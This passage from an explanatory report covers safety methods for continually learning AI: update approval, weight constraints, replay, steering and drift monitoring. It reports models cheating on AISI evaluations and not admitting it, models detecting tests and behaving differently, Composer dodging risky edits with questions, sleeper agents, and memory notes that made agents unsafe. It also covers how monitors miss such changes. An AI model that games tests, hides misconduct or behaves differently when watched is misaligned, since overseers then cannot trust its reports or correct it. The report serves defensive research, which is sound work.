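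*L* = *d* − √(2 ln(1/*a*)/*n*) − *b* − √(8 ln(1/*a*)/*m*)

Here *d* is the average improvement that the evaluator reports over *n* tasks, and *b* is the average amount by which it overestimates improvement on the *m* tasks that the trustworthy judge also scored. The square roots allow for sampling error in the two samples, and *a* is the chance of error that the company accepts in each. The new version passes if *L* is above a minimum improvement on the main goal and above a limit on losses, such as −0.20, on each protected ability.

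*a* gets smaller with every new version. A company that tested each of 100 useless updates with a 5% chance of error would expect to approve about five of them. Lonkar divides a single 5% allowance among all future tests, giving the *j*th version a share proportional to 1/*j*², so that the chance of ever approving a bad update stays below 5%. This guarantee holds only if the samples are representative and the trustworthy judge measures the right thing.

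### How an optimistic evaluator defeats naive approval

Lonkar tested the procedure in a simulation of 3,000 runs, each with ten proposed updates. Each update was equally likely to be good, with a true effect of +0.25, or harmful, with a true effect of −0.10. It needed a cautious estimate of at least +0.05 to pass. In the worst case, the evaluator scored every update 0.25 too high, so harmful updates appeared to have an effect of +0.15.

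A naive version of the procedure, which allowed for sampling error but not for evaluator bias, accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 runs. The chance that all ten updates in a run were good was 1 in 1,024, so about three runs should have contained no harmful update, and the naive version failed in essentially all the others. When the evaluator was only 0.10 too high, harmful updates appeared to have no effect, and the naive version accepted none of them. Overestimation by the evaluator becomes dangerous once it is large enough to lift a harmful update over the threshold, and more testing with the same evaluator does not help.

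The strict version accepted no harmful updates in any of these runs, but it also rejected many good ones. With 5,000 tasks in each sample, it accepted between 52.6% and 76.2% of good updates, depending on the evaluator's bias. It rejected the others because the two square roots in the formula add up to about 0.18 by the tenth update, so an update with no effect on a protected ability gets an estimate of about −0.18. That is close enough to the limit of −0.20 that chance often pushes the estimate past it. With 20,000 tasks in each sample, the strict version accepted every good update.

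Lonkar calculates that, for a system with three tests, reliably detecting an improvement 0.10 above the threshold could take 16,913 evaluator scores and 67,651 comparisons with the trustworthy judge for each test of the first update. If the judge is a person who needs two minutes for each comparison, one test would take more than 2,200 hours, or over a year of full-time work. The hundredth update needs nearly three times as many tasks. These are cautious upper estimates, and better statistical methods could reduce them, but a small company could not do anything close to this much work for a change to a few notes. It would do better to reserve the full procedure for large changes and use automatic scoring software, such as a suite of code tests, as the trustworthy judge.

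The strict version also fails if the comparison sample is unrepresentative. In another simulation, the evaluator was 0.25 too generous in the real test but only 0.05 too generous in the comparison sample. Harmful updates therefore appeared to have an effect of −0.10 + 0.25 − 0.05 = +0.10, and the strict version accepted at least one of them in every one of the 3,000 runs, even with 100,000 tasks in each sample. The payments company could easily have this problem if people checked the evaluator only on short, simple tasks.

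The simulation involved no AI agent, and Lonkar says a trial on a real one is still needed. The most serious failures also may not show up in an average. An update that makes the assistant send $1 million to the wrong account once in 50,000 tasks would barely change the assistant's average score, so the company needs a separate rule for such actions.

### Updates every few hours

Cursor's retraining of Composer shows how one company approves updates to a commercial product when speed is important. Jackson and colleagues report that after each round of training on users' reactions, Cursor runs the new version through several sets of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

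The cycle is short because, as Jain explains, the calculation behind this kind of training works only on actions from the version being trained, so Cursor has to release each new version to get data for the next. Jackson and colleagues add that older data makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A two-week approval process would therefore make the training worse. At Cursor's fastest pace, Lonkar's expensive hundredth update would arrive in three weeks.

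Because the tests compare each new version with the previous one, they can miss a gradual decline. An unnoticed loss of 0.1 percentage points per release would add up to about 14 points over the 144 releases in 30 days. Lonkar's fixed reference version is meant to prevent this. The company can replace the reference when it becomes outdated, but only after comparing the new one with the old. The losses allowed at each replacement still add up. If five replacements each lose 0.02, and a later version may fall another 0.02 below the last reference, the system could end up 0.12 below the original.

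Cursor's pre-release tests apparently missed Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits. The team caught the habit through monitoring. A model that asks more questions can still do well on a test of coding ability.

Jackson and colleagues are not very worried about such failures. They argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated task, and that each trick the model finds serves as a bug report. They also say that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That argument may be good enough for judging whether code suggestions are useful, but it is weaker for safety, because users sometimes want an assistant that skips warnings, and doing so may harm people outside the conversation. Cursor also expects users to respond less often as agents take on longer tasks, though to a complete result instead of a single edit. A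 bad habit could then do more damage before anyone complains.

### Legal approval in advance

Regulators face a similar problem with products that need official approval, because fully reviewing every update would make continual learning impossible. The European Union and the United States both address this by letting developers get approval for a plan of future changes.

The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements. A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* says that changes in a system that keeps learning after sale should not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. Recitals explain how to read the law but do not impose duties themselves. Another recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu,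 says providers should monitor their high-risk systems after sale, partly to deal with risks from continued learning.

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, with every rule originally due to take effect by 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Providers should therefore take their deadlines from the amended law, not older guides.

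When a manufacturer applies to sell a medical device that uses AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review a plan for later changes to the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), the FDA first finalised this guidance on 4 December 2024, replacing a draft from April 2023. The National Law Review dates the current version to 18 August 2025.

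A coding assistant at a payments company would probably fall outside both sets of rules, but a system that reads medical scans would not. Its manufacturer could plan to retrain it every month on new scans and release the result only if it missed no more tumours than the approved version. Lonkar's procedure, with its tests and limits fixed in advance, could form the core of such a plan. A plan for an assistant that stores whatever it finds useful would be much harder to write, since nobody can list in advance what it will store. The developer could at best fix the limits on its behaviour and the tests that enforce them, which is another reason to prefer bounded learning.

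Regulators also have trouble deciding which changes are large enough to matter. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) notes that the AI Act has no technical definition that separates fine-tuning from other modifications. For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines set a threshold of one third of the computing power used in the original training. Critics reply that some methods change a model's behaviour substantially with almost no computing power. The Memory Trap notes are an extreme example, since they made agents unsafe without any further training.

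The American system depends on how much manufacturers disclose in their plans. Afdideh and colleagues report that audits of FDA submissions, both old and recent, found that manufacturers often left out technical details needed to judge how reliable a model is and how it would change. Without those details, a hospital cannot tell whether the manufacturer's tests would catch a harmful update before it reached patients.

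## Limiting how far the weights can move

Cursor can use tests to reject a bad version of Composer only after training has produced it. A developer can also constrain training so that each learning step preserves chosen behaviour. These constraints matter only for systems that learn by changing their weights. Suppose the developer of the payments company's assistant starts retraining its model every night on the engineers' reactions. The model should learn their coding habits but still ask before it moves money.

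Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. Each step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, regardless of how this affects behaviour the examples don't cover. The methods below either add a term to the loss or restrict the step.

### Penalising distance from a trusted model

A common constraint is a penalty for answering differently from a trusted copy, usually the version that passed its tests. Developers measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trusted model gives answer *y* to a prompt with probability *p*(*y*), and the model in training gives it with probability *q*(*y*), then

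KL = Σ *p*(*y*) ln( *p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*) )

The sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge. The developer then trains on

loss = task loss + *λ* × average KL

where a larger *λ* holds the model closer to the trusted copy.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested this penalty on open models trained on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, all of which can cause emergent misalignment. The penalty was quite effective at preventing it, and the models' answers stayed coherent. But the models did poorly on a harmless made-up arithmetic task that required behaviour unlike the original model's, because the penalty discourages every departure from the old behaviour, whether or not it is harmful. The protection may also be short-lived.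 The paper cites work in which a little further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread.

An average can also hide a change in rare behaviour. Suppose one request in 10,000 asks for malware. The trusted model refuses 99% of these requests, and the retrained model refuses 1%. If refusing and complying are the only two answers, the KL divergence on those requests is 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5, which adds only about 0.00045 to the average over all requests. Now suppose the retrained model also chooses one style of code formatting 60% of the time, up from 50%, on half of all requests. This adds about 0.01 to the average, more than 20 times as much. The penalty for the new formatting is therefore far larger than the penalty for the collapse of refusals. If the nightly training data contains no malware requests, the penalty doesn't measure the collapse at all.

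The remedy is to measure the divergence on prompts where the dangerous behaviour would occur. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under idealised assumptions, the loss of a safety skill equals the KL divergence on prompts that call for that skill. Those prompts may look nothing like the training data. A developer can compute the penalty on a separate set of safety prompts and leave the model freer to change elsewhere, but the penalty then protects only the kinds of behaviour that those prompts cover.

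### Protecting important weights

Another approach is to let most weights move freely and hold back those that safe behaviour depends on. The developer runs the trusted model on examples of safe answers and measures how sharply the probability of those answers changes when each weight moves. This gives an importance *F* for each weight, called its Fisher information. In a well-known method, elastic weight consolidation, the developer then trains on

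loss = task loss + (*λ*/2) Σ *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*)²

where *w*ᵢ* is the trusted value of weight *i*.

Suppose one weight has an importance of 100 and another has an importance of 1, and training moves each by 0.1. With *λ* set to 1, the first move adds ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 to the penalty and the second adds 0.005. A limit on total distance would count both moves equally. Because some weights matter much more than others, a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour. Springer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safe behaviour, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect.

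They also tested whether the Fisher measure can predict damage. They trained two small models on seven datasets and calculated how far each update moved the weights in directions important to safety. When training could change all the weights, this score mostly separated the harmless datasets from the dangerous ones, even when the dangerous ones looked harmless. It failed on one set of ordinary instructions, chosen because training on them resembled training on harmful data. It was also unreliable when training changed only a small add-on to the model.

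Springer and colleagues used the measure to predict harm, not prevent it, so their results don't show how much a penalty would reduce learning. That should depend on how much the new task needs the same weights. According to *Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), methods of this kind need little storage and don't slow the finished model, since the developer keeps only the importance figures, not the old training data.

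### Replaying safety examples

Replay is the remedy from the one-weight model at the start. The developer mixes safety examples into the new training data and trains on

loss = (1 − *α*) × task loss + *α* × safety loss

where *α* sets the balance between them.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained several models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. Before this training, about 2% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded. Afterwards, between 20% and 60% did, depending on the model. With 3,000 safety examples added, less than 5% of the total, the rate stayed at about 2%. Some of the models had learned their values from the start of training, but this gave them no clear protection without the added safety examples.

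Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found replay less effective in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on database code, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 28.5% after five passes through the data and 45.0% after twenty. Mixing in safety examples reduced these figures to 20.0% and 38.5%. The two studies used different models, examples and attacks, so it is hard to say why their results differ so much. For a system that never stops training, the rise between five and twenty passes is the more worrying result.

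The choice of examples matters too. Kaczér and colleagues found that mixing in random examples of good answers left new learning intact but gave only moderate protection and made the models less coherent. They did better by selecting examples that a misaligned model finds surprising. Each example gets a score:

score = (loss under misaligned models − loss under aligned model) / (loss under aligned model + *ε*)

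The small number *ε* prevents very low losses from distorting the ranking. Suppose an answer has a loss of 1 under the aligned model and 3 under the misaligned ones. It scores about 2, and training on it strongly counters misalignment. An answer with losses of 1 and 1.1 scores only 0.1, so it adds little. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, and the researchers removed them because they made the models' replies to ordinary questions less coherent. The remaining examples gave the best overall results in their comparison, with good protection and no serious loss of learning. But a developer mainly worried about losing refusals would need to keep some among the examples.

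One drawback of replay is that the developer must store old examples, which may contain private data, and train on them again with every update.

### Training a small add-on

In low-rank adaptation, the frozen weights of one layer form a large grid of numbers, *W*₀, and the add-on that training changes is the product of two thin grids:

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 weights, or about 0.4% as many. This shared dimension, 8 in this example, is called the rank.

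An add-on this small can still undo safety training. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) used a rank-8 add-on to train a model to judge whether film reviews were positive. When one training example in ten was harmful, the model gave unsafe answers to 51% of harmful requests. Kaczér and colleagues cite cases in which even smaller add-ons, of rank 1 and in only a few layers, caused broad misalignment in a model with half a billion weights. The main safety advantage of an add-on is still that the developer can remove it.

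### In-Cell Learning

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, put a hard limit on how far each weight can move. Their method uses the rounding in compressed models. Companies often distribute a model with each weight rounded to one of 16 values, multiplied by a scale that a group of weights shares. Every number in a small interval around a stored value rounds to that value, so a weight can move within the interval without changing the rounded file. The researchers set each weight to

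*w* = *ŵ* + *M* tanh(*s* × *a*)

Here *ŵ* is the stored value, *M* is the largest move allowed, *a* comes from a trained add-on, and *s* is a fixed multiplier. The output of tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so if *ŵ* is 0.50 and *M* is 0.04, the weight stays between 0.46 and 0.54 however long training continues. The set of reachable weights is therefore fixed before training begins. The developer can also recover the released file exactly by removing the update.

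Models can still learn a lot within these limits. They stored between 83% and 99% of a collection of real facts in their weights. In two longer runs, an 8-billion-weight model learned six tasks in sequence while replaying material from earlier ones. At the end, it could still recall at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on each earlier task. But it learned later tasks less well, with recall of a newly taught task falling from 0.76 for the first task to 0.38 for the last in one run, and from 0.82 to 0.45 in the other. Using a low-rank add-on also reduces how much a model can learn. When the researchers trained each weight separately within the same limits, a model absorbed 2.4 to 3.5 times as much as with an add-on of rank 64, for the same loss of other abilities.

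Liu and colleagues tested factual knowledge, not safety, and they don't claim that tests of the released model still hold for the updated one. One of their results supports that caution. They took an update whose training had gone badly wrong and moved every weight back inside its interval. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, was still about 2.1 million, compared with 10 to 30 for the working model. If a model can lose nearly all its ability while its weights stay within their intervals, it could presumably also lose a habit of asking for approval.

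The weights also run out of room to move within their intervals. The researchers restored that room after every second task by rounding the updated weights again, which produced a new file and new intervals. In some runs, rounding again changed about a third of the stored values. Each file's intervals limit only the learning that follows, so the weights can keep moving further from the first tested version.

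### Removing the part of an update that harms safety

A developer can also correct each step before taking it. Picture a model with two weights. Its safety loss, measured on a set of safety examples, rises fastest in the direction *s* = (0, 1). Training on the new task proposes a step *u*. If *u* · *s* is positive, the step would make the model less safe, and the developer subtracts the part that points along *s*:

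*u*′ = *u* − ( *u* · *s* / ‖*s*‖² ) *s*

If *u* = (3, 1), then *u* · *s* = 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 and ‖*s*‖² = 1, so *u*′ = (3, 1) − (0, 1) = (3, 0). The length falls from √10, about 3.16, to 3, so the step keeps about 95% of its length. If the task's step is instead (1, 3), then *u* · *s* = 3 and *u*′ = (1, 0), so the step keeps only about 32% of its length.

The correction reduces learning by more than it shortens the step. If *u* is the direction that improves task performance fastest, the immediate gain from a small step is proportional to the step's overlap with *u*. The corrected step (3, 0) keeps 9/10 of the gain, and (1, 0) keeps 1/10. The correction therefore removes little of the learning when the task mostly depends on other weights, but most of it when the task largely consists of becoming less safe, as it would if the engineers were teaching the assistant to skip approvals.

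Most measured updates have been like (3, 1) or better. Yi and colleagues found that task and safety updates hardly conflicted when the task data was harmless. Even when all the task data was harmful, removing the conflicting part of the update would have left about 99% of its length. But Zhang and colleagues found that harmless maths and code updates mostly conflicted with safety.

The method of Yi and colleagues follows the formula above and then adds a step that reduces the KL divergence on 100 safety examples. They tested it with 5% to 25% harmful data. On average, the method cut the share of harmful requests that got unsafe answers from 49.4% under ordinary training to 4.0%, while accuracy on the film reviews fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%.

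Zhang and colleagues remove about ten directions at each step and estimate them from a single safety example, a refusal to explain how to bypass safety checks. They compared their method with others on Llama-3.1-8B, using a mixture of maths problems and harmful examples.

| Training method | Harmful requests answered | Maths accuracy | Computing time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.4% | 84.9% | 1.26 |
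| Safety examples mixed in | 29.4% | 82.7% | 1.66 |
| Alternating task and safety training | 12.6% | 83.2% | 1.52 |
| Harmful directions removed | 0.0% | 84.7% | 1.61 |

Removing 100 or 1,000 directions instead of ten lowered maths accuracy noticeably, since it left fewer directions in which the model could learn.

In the tests on database code, the method reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered to zero, below the model's starting rate of 1.5%. Removing only harmful changes should not make a model safer than it was at the start, but Zhang and colleagues explain that some task updates happen to improve safety and that their method leaves those in place. The model may also have become more likely to refuse requests in general, which this measure cannot rule out.

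### Why the guarantee covers only small steps

The correction relies on the safety loss having a constant slope, which is nearly true close to the starting point. Suppose the safety loss is *y* + 0.05*x*², where *x* and *y* are the two weights. At (0, 0) it rises fastest along (0, 1), as before. If the slope were constant, the corrected step (3, 0) would leave the safety loss unchanged, but it raises the loss by 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. The uncorrected step would have raised it by 1.45.

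Smaller steps help only if the developer keeps remeasuring the direction in which the safety loss rises fastest. Without remeasuring, ten steps of (0.3, 0) end at the same point as one step of (3, 0) and raise the loss by the same 0.45. By then the loss rises fastest along (0.3, 1), so the original measurement is out of date. If the developer remeasures before each of the ten steps and corrects the step accordingly, the total rise is only about 0.04.

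Springer and colleagues argue that a real model can drift into danger in this way even if its first steps avoid the dangerous direction completely. Suppose curvature bends the model's path towards the sensitive weights, so that the distance it moves in the dangerous direction grows with the square of training time. The harm grows with the square of that distance, and therefore with the fourth power of time. Doubling the training time then multiplies the harm by 16, which would look like a sudden failure after a quiet period. They prove this for the early part of training under certain conditions, but their experiments did not directly measure the fourth-power growth.

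They conclude that existing ways of removing harmful directions address only the start of training. That seems too strong for methods that remeasure the safety direction at every step, as those of Yi, Zhang and their colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues report that their method kept attack rates close to zero even in longer training. The conclusion does apply to a developer who measures the direction once and reuses it every night for a month.

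The guarantee also covers only the harms that the developer measures. When Zhang and colleagues used a safety example about one type of crime, it didn't always protect against others, although an example of a general refusal worked across many types. All of these were requests that a model should refuse. Asking for approval before a legitimate payment is a different habit, and an example of refusing to bypass safety checks might not protect it. The payments company's developer would need examples of that habit and tests that try to break it.

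### Protecting abilities during safety training

A developer can also use the same calculation in reverse, to protect useful abilities while teaching safety. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, call their version orthogonal gradient projection. They use 100 to 200 examples of each general ability to estimate which directions matter for it, then remove those directions from every safety update. They trained two models on 10,000 safety examples, in some runs by having them imitate sample answers and in others by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

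| Model and training | Score | Before | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, model answers | Resisting harmful requests | 44.8 | 90.5 | 87.4 |
| | Following instructions | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | Resisting harmful requests | 56.6 | 97.7 | 85.9 |
| | Following instructions | 67.3 | 41.2 | 63.8 |

These runs trained the models to be safer, so limiting how far the weights could move made that safety training less effective. Qwen's resistance to harmful requests was about 3 points lower, but it recovered most of its lost ability to follow instructions. Llama's resistance was nearly 12 points lower, and it recovered about 23 points of instruction-following. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the system is used for.

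The researchers remeasured the protected directions every 5 steps when training with DPO and every 30 when training on model answers. When they measured them only once with DPO, Qwen scored 1.5% on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 3.4% when they remeasured regularly, which supports the argument about outdated directions. Training on model answers took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, 1 hour 49 minutes without it, and 4 hours 5 minutes when they replayed 10,000 general examples instead of using projection.

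### Training on the task and on ethics together

Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, has the model supply its own safety examples. After it answers a prompt, a frozen copy judges whether the motive, reasoning and result were ethical. If they were not, the system generates an ethical alternative and stores the two answers as a pair. Each training step then uses

loss = task loss + 0.1 × preference loss

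and the preference loss is the one from DPO:

−ln *σ*( *β* [ ln( *π*(good) / *π*₀(good) ) − ln( *π*(bad) / *π*₀(bad) ) ] )

Here *π* is the probability that the current model gives an answer, *π*₀ is the frozen copy's probability, *β* sets the strength of the preference, and *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the good answer over the bad one more strongly than the frozen copy does.

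Kolář trained the small model Qwen3-4B to write code that cheats, a task that can cause emergent misalignment. A larger model graded its answers to 24 harmless questions. Over five runs, the average alignment score was 91 with the combined loss and 85 without it. The combined loss therefore protected the model's wider behaviour, but the model still learned to cheat just as well. Training took about 3% longer. Attempts that used only good answers, without bad ones for contrast, failed.

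The difference of six points is hard to interpret, because the grader gave scores of 85 or 90 to some answers that showed no misalignment by human standards. The method also missed a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave only after a particular trigger, until the trigger appeared. Kolář argues by induction that if the original model is ethical, each later one will be too. This argument works only if the frozen copy catches every kind of bad answer that training might produce, and the sleeper agent is a counterexample.

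### Preventative steering

As a language model works, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in these activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice. To find it, a researcher has the model answer the same questions under a malicious instruction and under a helpful one, and subtracts the average activations:

*e* = average(malicious) − average(helpful)

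Developers can use such vectors to detect a trait. In preventative steering, they add the vector to the activations during training, with strength *α*:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* *e*

A developer can keep malice out of a model's weights by adding a malice vector during training and removing it afterward. Suppose fitting the training examples requires a malice level of 5 and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until they supply all 5. If the vector supplies 5 instead, the weights' contribution stays at 0, and the malice disappears when the developer removes the vector. If the vector supplies 7, training moves the weights' contribution to −2.

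In the comparison by Kaczér and colleagues, steering models towards malice during training was excellent at preventing emergent misalignment when they learned from written examples, and their answers stayed coherent. When models learned from rewards, however, steering could stop them from learning the task at all. This is probably because these models learn from their own attempts, and steering towards malice can make those attempts too poor to earn a reward. A developer who retrained an assistant on users' reactions, as Cursor does, would need to test steering carefully before relying on it.

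Inoculation prompting, a simpler related method, replaces the vector with an instruction during training telling the model it is malicious. It prevented misalignment well in a model with 32 billion weights and less well in one with 7 billion.

### Brief character training before each release

Character training teaches a model the general traits its developer wants, such as honesty. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers could give a continually learning model a small amount of it every day before they redeploy the model. The essay cites a 2026 work by Jackson and colleagues, apparently the account of Composer's retraining, for a similar protocol. Jackson and colleagues show that a company can keep to such a schedule, but they don't mention character training, so their work is no evidence that daily character training works.

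The closest evidence from a large developer comes from OpenAI, which trained a model on its usual mixture of tasks plus a small fraction of examples that rewarded beneficial traits. OpenAI reports that the improvement extended well beyond those examples. But this was one training run, and a continually learning system would need the effect to hold through hundreds of updates.

Whether brief sessions are enough depends on how much more they repair as the damage grows. Suppose each day's learning lowers the assistant's rate of asking for approval by 0.5 percentage points, and a daily session repairs a fifth of the total loss. The loss then settles at 2.5 points before each session and 2 points after it. But if each session repairs a fixed 0.3 points, the loss grows by 0.2 points a day, or about 6 points a month. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the assistant with the original tested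 version.

Character training can also undo useful learning, because it changes the same weights that hold what the engineers have taught the assistant. For example, a session that restores caution might also remove a useful coding habit. A developer could use orthogonal gradient projection to protect such habits during each session, but according to the essay, it is unclear whether methods that let a model keep learning skills will work as well for its values.

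## Monitoring the system as it learns

The payments company should test its assistant before the assistant starts learning, to have a baseline for later results. If the assistant refuses 90% of malware requests in June, the company needs to know whether it refused 99% or 90% in January. The company should also keep the original snapshot and test it alongside the current assistant on the same machines. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found that an unchanged model's scores varied by up to about 3 percentage points from one server to another.

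Scores also vary on a single server, because a model's answers are partly random. Kaplan measured this by having each of 40 model versions answer the same questions twice. A version's two scores typically differed by about 3 points. An operator who doesn't measure this variation may mistake it for drift.

A baseline also needs enough data. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes taking the baseline from a system's first 20 interactions and combining 12 measures into one stability score between 0 and 1. An alarm sounds when the score stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. But a fault that occurs once in 100 interactions has an 82% chance of not appearing in the first 20. The combined score can also hide a serious change. The rate at which people have to step in contributes only about 0.07 to the total, so its worst possible reading would lower a perfect score only to about 0.93. Rath's results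 all come from simulations, so they don't show how well the score works on real systems.

### Repeated probes

A probe is a fixed test question or task that the operator repeats over time. The company needs probes for over-suspicion as well as for harmful compliance, since an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score on malware requests. It could write them in pairs. For example, an engineer could ask the assistant to delete a live customer table, once without approval and once with approval on file, and the assistant should do the work only when the approval is on file. The company should load the memory store before each test, or it will be testing an assistant that has learned nothing from its notes.

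Small sets of probes can detect only large changes. Kaplan used 30 questions, each in six wordings, to test whether models would take more resources or access than a task required. The smallest drift this test could detect was about 3 points in a model that gave the safe answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points in models that gave it less often. For a set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. To tell a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%, an operator needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version. Spending more on the program that grades the answers would help little, because the program caused only 2% to 16% of the variability.

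The company should report each kind of probe separately. In Kaplan's preliminary run, a model's overall score across seven dispositions didn't change, although two of the seven shifted clearly. The company should also keep testing even if early results show no problem. *Objective Matters* (2026) measured dark personality traits in a model during training on maths problems and found a pronounced change only after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens.

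For questions whose correct answers change as the assistant learns, Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* suggests testing whether two answers agree. A self-driving car should follow traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. Similarly, the assistant should apply the current approval rule whether the engineer is polite or rude.

### Real actions and complaints

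Models often notice when they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behavior on a test of respecting warnings with their behavior in similar situations in real coding work. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases. Yet they respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In many runs, they had guessed the test's purpose wrong. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about warnings, but only 23% of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions.

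OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing them. If the gap between tests and real use stayed constant, it would cancel out when the company compared two versions of its assistant. But an assistant that keeps learning could get better at recognising the tests, so its scores would improve while its behaviour in real use did not.

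The company therefore also needs records of what the assistant does, such as payments made without approval, deleted tests and attempts to reach systems outside its task. Asking the assistant what it did is a poor substitute. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, tested five leading models in 475 runs each, and all five cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that, when asked, the models admitted the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI used an automated monitor to find the cheating, and estimated how much the monitor missed by checking it against examples that people had found by hand.

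Complaints reveal over-suspicion more reliably than over-compliance. An engineer will probably complain if the assistant refuses a routine backup, but probably won't if it lets them skip an approval step. The company can also count refusals. If the assistant handles 2,000 legitimate requests a day, a rise in unwarranted refusals from 1% to 5% raises the daily count from 20 to 100, which is easy to see. Someone still has to read a sample of the refusals, because a week of real attacks would also increase them. Invented policies and unfounded accusations in the sample are stronger evidence of paranoia than the count.

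### The memory store

Reading new notes every day can reveal a problem before the assistant has acted on it. The company could have a program find the notes added or changed since the previous day and flag those about approvals, trust, users' motives or the monitoring itself for a person to read. This works well for an obvious instruction such as "skip confirmations", and it shows the company which note to remove.

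It is not as good at predicting effects, since notes that looked harmless affected later sessions in both the Memory Trap and the working-conditions experiments. So the company should also load each day's new notes into a copy of the assistant and run the probes on it. If that copy fails more often than a copy without the notes, the notes are probably the cause.

### Persona vectors and other internal signals

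When a system learns through its weights, there are no notes to read, but a developer can look for changes in its activations. One way is to use the persona vectors from preventative steering, each of which corresponds to a trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a developer can extract one automatically from a plain description of the trait. To use it as a detector, the developer gives the same neutral prompts to the original and current models, averages each model's activations *h*, and measures how far the average has moved along the vector *d*, which has a length of 1:

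shift = *h*(current) · *d* − *h*(original) · *d*

For example, let *d* = (0.6, 0.8). If the average activations move from (2, 1) to (3, 2), the reading rises from 2.0 to 3.4, a shift of 1.4 towards the trait. The shift can appear even if the model doesn't misbehave during the test.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor from seven such directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, flattery and confidence. They trained four small open models on several datasets and, every ten steps, used 115 neutral prompts to measure how far the model had shifted along each direction. They fitted a statistical model to predict from these shifts what share of answers would be misaligned, and the monitor raised an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6%. They then tested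 the monitor on 468 checkpoints from training on three new datasets; 217 of the checkpoints were dangerous by the same standard.

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One malice vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the activation shift in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

A single persona vector was almost as good as the seven-trait monitor at catching dangerous versions, but it raised far more false alarms. At Cursor's fastest pace of 144 releases in 30 days, the single vector's 25.5% false-alarm rate would mean about 37 false alarms a month, compared with about three at the seven-trait monitor's 2.0%. The seven-trait monitor might raise even fewer on a stable system, because all five of its false alarms came from training runs that later became dangerous.

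The monitoring method rarely gave advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it flagged the problem before misbehaviour passed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Its main advantage is that each check takes little compute, so a developer can run it on every update and save more demanding tests for suspicious ones.

The monitor also has to fit the system it watches. When training changed all the weights instead of a small add-on, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On one larger model it missed all of them before recalibration and 16.4% after. It also failed when the model started out misaligned, and recalibration didn't fix that, so a developer should calibrate it before the system starts learning. Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor only on models that learned from written examples, so it is not yet known whether the method works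 for a model like Composer, which learns from rewards.

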